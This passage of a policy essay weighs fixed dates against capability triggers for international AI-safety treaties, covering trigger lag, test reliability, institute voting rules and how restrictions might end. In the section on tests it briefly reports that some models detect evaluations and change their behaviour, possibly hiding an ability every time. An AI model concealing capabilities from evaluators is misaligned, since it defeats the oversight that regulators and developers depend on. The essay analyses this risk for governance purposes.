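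| Hinton's year | 1 year | Almost none | No time left | Time for a modest agreement |
| Median of 2050 | Decades | Plenty | Talks start in 2042 instead of 2044 | Talks start in 2046 |

In November 2026, four months after publishing Plan A, members of its team said they expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. That is before the election in which the plan's president wins office. On that forecast, a deal in 2029 could still prevent superintelligence if takeoff were slow, but it would come too late to stop AI from automating AI research. The plan's principles might still hold, but its dates probably don't, which strengthens Kokotajlo's case for starting with American rules.

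Advice to prepare depends least on the forecast, because verification tools would be useful in either 2028 or 2048. MIRI's advice also changes little with the forecast, but partly because MIRI gives little weight to the harm of halting too early. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near has no reason to accept that advice just because it is stable.

Several of these dates follow the political calendar. The Red Lines organisers planned around summits and UN meetings, Guterres's 2026 target for weapons talks fell in his last year in office, and Plan A waits for a presidential election. This is practical, since leaders often make decisions when they have to meet each other or face voters. But planners can use an election only to judge when a deal is likely. If the latest start date falls before January 2029, governments will have to begin with the leaders they have.

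## Should states commit to a date or to a trigger?

States could sign a treaty now and agree to restrict AI only when tests show that danger is near, instead of on a set date. Governments that disagree by decades about when AI will become dangerous could then sign the same text.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a treaty with a trigger, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in Time in November 2024. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test AI models, would decide when that point had come. An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post credits the treaty with "solving the timing problem", because it would limit AI only when serious threats were close, whether that took two years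 or ten.

### How the conditional treaty would work

Under the treaty described in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a compute threshold would determine which models need oversight. Earlier proposals for international agreements put this threshold anywhere from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but this treaty would let the institutes choose the figure. The institutes would test each model above it at intervals during development, with access to the model's internal workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause. The rules would ideally cover military models too. Unlike some other proposals, they would not exempt an international research laboratory.

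The treaty is probably easier to negotiate than an immediate halt because nobody has to give up much when they sign. Companies could go on improving their models until the institutes objected, and someone who expects AGI in 2050 could regard the treaty as a precaution with little downside.

But a trigger only determines when the restrictions begin, and governments still have to work out when the treaty must be ready. *Time* acknowledges that after another breakthrough, developers might reach AGI with a few months of training, so the rules have to be in place before then. If the danger appears in the third year of a five-year negotiation, the trigger will not yet have legal force.

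### How much warning a trigger needs

A trigger also takes time to work. Its lag is the time between a dangerous capability appearing and development stopping:

**lag = wait for the next test + time to agree on the result + time to stop**

Suppose the institutes test each leading model every six months, governments take three months to agree on the result, and companies take three more to stop. If a dangerous capability appears the day after a test, development continues for another 12 months. The average lag is nine months, because the average wait for a test is three, but a cautious planner has to allow for 12.

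| Design | Longest wait for a test | Time to agree | Time to stop | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| Monthly tests | 1 month | 3 months | 3 months | 7 months |
| Monthly tests, stop first and argue later | 1 month | None | 3 months | 4 months |
| The same, with a rehearsed shutdown | 1 month | None | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |

Changing the procedure produces the largest reductions. In the third design, companies must begin stopping as soon as a test gives a bad result, and the restrictions lapse unless governments later confirm them. A false alarm would set a company's work back several months, so companies would probably fight this rule harder than any other.

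The lag, like the lead time, must be subtracted from the time available. In the earlier worked example, the checks start working at the end of 2031, one year before the point of no return. A 12-month lag would use up that year, so governments would have to start talks at the end of 2026 instead of 2027 to keep the safety margin. A conditional treaty therefore needs an earlier start than one that restricts AI from its first day, unless its milder terms shorten the negotiations.

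The lag also limits how dangerous a capability states can choose as the trigger. The table below shows the latest point at which that capability can appear if development has to stop before 100%. The percentages come from the growth curve in Gan's takeoff model, where 100% means that AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Longest lag | 9-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
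|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Before takeoff starts | 10% | 21% |
| 6 months | 12% | 29% | 40% |
| 3 months | 34% | 49% | 58% |
| 1 month | 65% | 75% | 80% |

With a 12-month lag and an 18-month takeoff, governments would have to stop development because of a model that had covered only a tenth of the distance, and many people would reasonably doubt that it was dangerous. If governments waited for the halfway mark, development would stop nine months after takeoff had ended. Gan's scenario puts three quarters of the danger in the second half of the scale, so this trigger would do almost nothing.

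### Tests that stop working

A trigger needs a test that still works at the level where the restrictions begin. This is hard to achieve with METR's time horizon. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when its horizon reaches 1,000 hours, or about six months of skilled work. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold during a 12-month lag, so the trigger has to be 125 hours. At METR's fastest doubling time, 89 days, it has to be about 58 hours. But METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours, which the best models have already reached. Governments therefore couldn't reliably tell when a model reached 125 hours, and a 16-hour trigger would require them to restrict AI immediately.

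Tests can also miss a dangerous model. If each six-monthly test has a 20% chance of missing the danger, and the misses are independent, there is a 20% chance that the longest lag grows from 12 months to at least 18. The misses may not be independent, though. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly. A model that hid an ability once could hide it every time, in which case more frequent tests would not help. Institutes with access to a model's internal workings might have a better chance of detecting the ability.

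A trigger can also be set off by a model that isn't dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. It might answer questions about biology well and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests stronger tests, such as a randomised trial of whether beginners with AI help can do the work. The results could persuade a sceptical government to stop a valuable project, but a trial might take months, which would lengthen the lag.

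Several proposals would put the burden of proof on developers instead. The treaty's proposers wrote in Time that a company could keep developing more general AI if it showed that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, the level they say society accepts for nuclear reactors. Showing this with 95% confidence from operating experience alone would take about 150,000 years without an accident (3 ÷ 0.00002), summed across all copies of the system. Nuclear engineers can instead calculate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its parts, such as pumps and valves. Nobody knows how to do that for a large AI model, and the UK's institute has said that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. Strict enforcement of the standard would therefore have much the same effect as a halt.

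IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, recommends making red lines testable before there is a meaningful risk that AI will cross them. This is sensible advice, but it means that the test designers also face a deadline.

### Who declares the threshold crossed

One of the IDAIS red lines is that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Governments could disagree about whether the losses from the Hugging Face breach were serious enough to cross this line.

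The United States and China face the same difficulty with their planned incident channel. They would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents and then agree on when to notify each other, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thinks a likely threshold is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Many break-ins would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Notifying another government is a small commitment, so agreeing on when to stop a company's most valuable project would be much harder.

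The safety institutes are independent of the companies but not of their governments. The US institute is part of the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls against China. Scholefield and colleagues note that China had no single official institute in early 2025, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work. For security reasons, each institute might be able to examine only its own country's models in depth. Each government would then have to trust its rival's institute to report a danger that the rival government would rather ignore.

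The voting rule also matters. Suppose an American and a Chinese institute each recognise a real danger 80% of the time, raise a false alarm in 10% of tests, and make their mistakes independently.

| Who can stop development | Real dangers caught | False alarms per test |
|---|---|---|
| Either institute alone | 96% | 19% |
| Both institutes together | 64% | 1% |

With two tests a year, the first rule has a 34% chance each year of stopping development needlessly. The second rule misses more than a third of real dangers. It also gives each country a veto, which the leading country would have the most reason to use.

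Governments already use a trigger in disease control, which Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, recommends as a model for AI. States must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of certain outbreaks, and its director-general decides, with advice from a committee of experts, whether to declare an international emergency. Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but the WHO did not declare an emergency until August. In January 2020 the committee was divided over the new coronavirus, and the WHO declared an emergency a week later. Given these delays, it is plausible to assume that states would take three months to agree on an AI test result. But the WHO's declarations only lead to recommendations, and governments might argue for longer if a declaration meant shutting down their leading companies.

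Companies have also tried conditional commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, after more than two years, and the new version no longer contains that commitment in its original form (Anthropic, 2026). AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that the company found capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. A treaty would not make the thresholds clearer, and its members would have more reason than a single company to exploit the ambiguity.

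### The case against dates

A date is much easier to check than a capability, but climate campaigners have found that dates bring other problems. In 2018 the UN's climate panel concluded that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052. Headlines turned this range into a warning that the world had 12 years left to avoid catastrophe. They used the earliest date in the forecast and did not mention how much risk it represented.

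*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) warns that people may stop believing climate scientists if a deadline passes without a disaster. A deadline can also make people fatalistic. It appeals mainly to people who are already worried and may alienate everyone else. Governments can also use talk of an emergency to justify authoritarian measures.

They also expect policymakers to look for ways to extend a deadline instead of meeting it. For instance, governments could let temperatures exceed the limit temporarily and promise to bring them down later. AI campaigners face a similar temptation, because the "political agreement" in one account of the Red Lines call would be easier to reach than the operational agreement the call itself asked for, though much less useful.

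Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) discusses a deadline set in 2017, when seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in *Nature* that the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions did not start to fall by 2020. Emissions fell in 2020 because of the pandemic, then rose again. Governments kept negotiating after the missed deadline, but it is harder to tell whether missing it made the public more fatalistic.

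Haste can also weaken an agreement. In 2007 governments gave themselves two years to agree on a new climate deal. When they met in Copenhagen in 2009, they still disagreed widely, and the conference merely "took note" of a short nonbinding accord.

A deadline can weaken the bargaining position of the side that sets it. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a gain, and each round of delay makes the gain worth less to them. If each round reduces the gain's value by 10% for both parties, the one that proposes first gets 53% of the gain. If the reduction is 10% for that party but only 2% for the other, the first party's share falls to 17%. A president who had publicly promised an AI treaty by a certain date would likewise lose more from delay than the other government, which could hold out for better terms. The problem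 would be smaller if both governments feared the same danger, since delay would then hurt both.

### What a date is good for

The strongest objection to climate deadlines applies less well to AI. Asayama and colleagues call the climate deadline an illusory cliff edge because most climate damage comes gradually or intermittently, so action after 2030 would still help. If AI has a point of no return, then its cliff edge is real, though someone who regards AI as a normal technology would call that one illusory too.

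Dates also get people to act. Asayama and colleagues acknowledge that the 12-year deadline may have increased the sense of urgency, as the youth climate movement suggests. In *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline*, Dierickx (2019) replies that UN negotiations and social movements already organise around a temperature target, and asks why anyone would work against that. A date works even better inside a bureaucracy, because officials can plan budgets, staff and meetings around it. Two years after Copenhagen, governments agreed to finish a new climate agreement by 2015, and they adopted the Paris Agreement in December of that year. So a deadline doesn't have to produce a weak text, though the negotiators succeeded partly by letting each country choose its own emissions target.

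States could address much of the complaint about false alarms by stating a rule for revising the date. For example, a government could name a panel of forecasters in advance and ask them each January when the chance of automated AI research will reach 10%. If the panel's date moved from 2030 to 2031, the latest start date would also move a year later, and the government would not have to explain the change as a failed prediction.

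The rule would also stop politicians from extending the deadline whenever it became inconvenient. But a date that moved with every new forecast would be no use to officials. One solution is to accept an earlier date at once but a later one only after two forecasts in a row support it. The government would then sometimes act too soon, but that is better than acting too late if starting talks early does little harm.

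### Combining dates and triggers

Since dates and triggers fail in different ways, a treaty can use both.

| Design | Uncertainty it handles | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A date for signature and working checks, then a trigger for restrictions | When AI will become dangerous | The tests miss the danger, or the lag is too long |
| Stages that begin with transparency | Whether governments will ever accept limits | AI becomes dangerous during an early stage |
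| Restrictions first, conditions for lifting them later | What would make AI development safe | Governments refuse to sign, or the agreement lapses |
| Regular review dates | How fast chips and algorithms improve | The limits go out of date between reviews |
| A right to withdraw | What countries outside the agreement will do | A member leaves for some other reason |

The first design keeps the main advantage of the conditional treaty and adds the deadline it lacks. Governments would commit to a date by which the institutes must have agreed on their tests, inspectors must have working equipment, and companies must have rehearsed a shutdown. Officials can check each of these without predicting anything about AI. If the tests weren't ready by then, the treaty could require a temporary freeze on larger training runs, so that a government could not avoid restrictions by delaying the tests.

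Scher and colleagues describe a staged version of their halt, which would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to the full agreement. Governments could then act now, even though they lack the political will for a halt. The danger is that they stop after the first stage. Scholefield and colleagues describe a partial remedy that other researchers have suggested for framework conventions, which is to list the later protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating them.

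How often governments should review the limits depends on how quickly the technology changes. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to review compute thresholds once a year or as often as every couple of months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the middle case used earlier, a threshold will be six times too high by the time of a yearly review, but about 35% too high if reviews happen every two months. Monitoring has the same problem, because the response window shrinks during a pause. Governments that review the agreement once a year have to start with enough monitoring for the window they expect at the end of the year.

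### How the restrictions would end

An agreement that restricts AI from the start needs a way to decide when development can safely resume, though it doesn't need a test that detects danger in time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July 2026 paper by Lennart Finke, surveys earlier treaties on weapons and the environment for a precedent. None of them specifies conditions that would end the treaty because it had achieved its purpose, and most set out only how a country can leave.

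Finke grades seven possible conditions for relaxing a limit on training compute by how well each one tracks the real risk (accuracy) and how much freedom it leaves each country (sovereignty).

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
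| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body specifies later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are one researcher's judgement, but they show why the choice is difficult. The most accurate condition, progress in preparedness, has little precedent and is harder to verify than a date. Finke describes a test of an AI system's safeguards in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make it produce harmful answers. Nobody found a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. If the agreement had required only the first test, governments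 would have relaxed the limits a few days before learning that the safeguards didn't work.

People could also manipulate the conditions. Companies would work hard to pass whatever test the agreement specified, whether or not doing so made their systems safer. If the restrictions were to end after a period without serious incidents, someone who wanted to keep them in place could cause an incident.

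A fixed time limit is harder to manipulate than a trigger, but developers who expected the agreement to lapse could use the final months to prepare for a race. Lobbyists would also know when to press governments not to renew it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, ran until at least the end of 1936. Japan gave the required two years' notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed as the naval powers were rearming.

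Finke recommends an agreement in two stages. Restrictions would apply from the start, unlike under the Vienna Convention, because AI is advancing much faster than the ozone layer thinned. During the first five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the restrictions, which would have to address AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions within those five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

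A member could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. Four months seems short compared with the 12 months in Scher and colleagues' draft. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

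The plan is weakest when members disagree. An extension needs their consent, so a government that wanted the restrictions to end could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. Negotiators could instead keep the limits in force until members agreed to relax them. But a government that wanted to hold back its rivals could then block every relaxation, so fewer countries might sign. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members approve the next stage if unanimity seems unlikely. That would help in a large agreement, but the United States and China would both insist on belonging to the group, and each would probably still want a veto.
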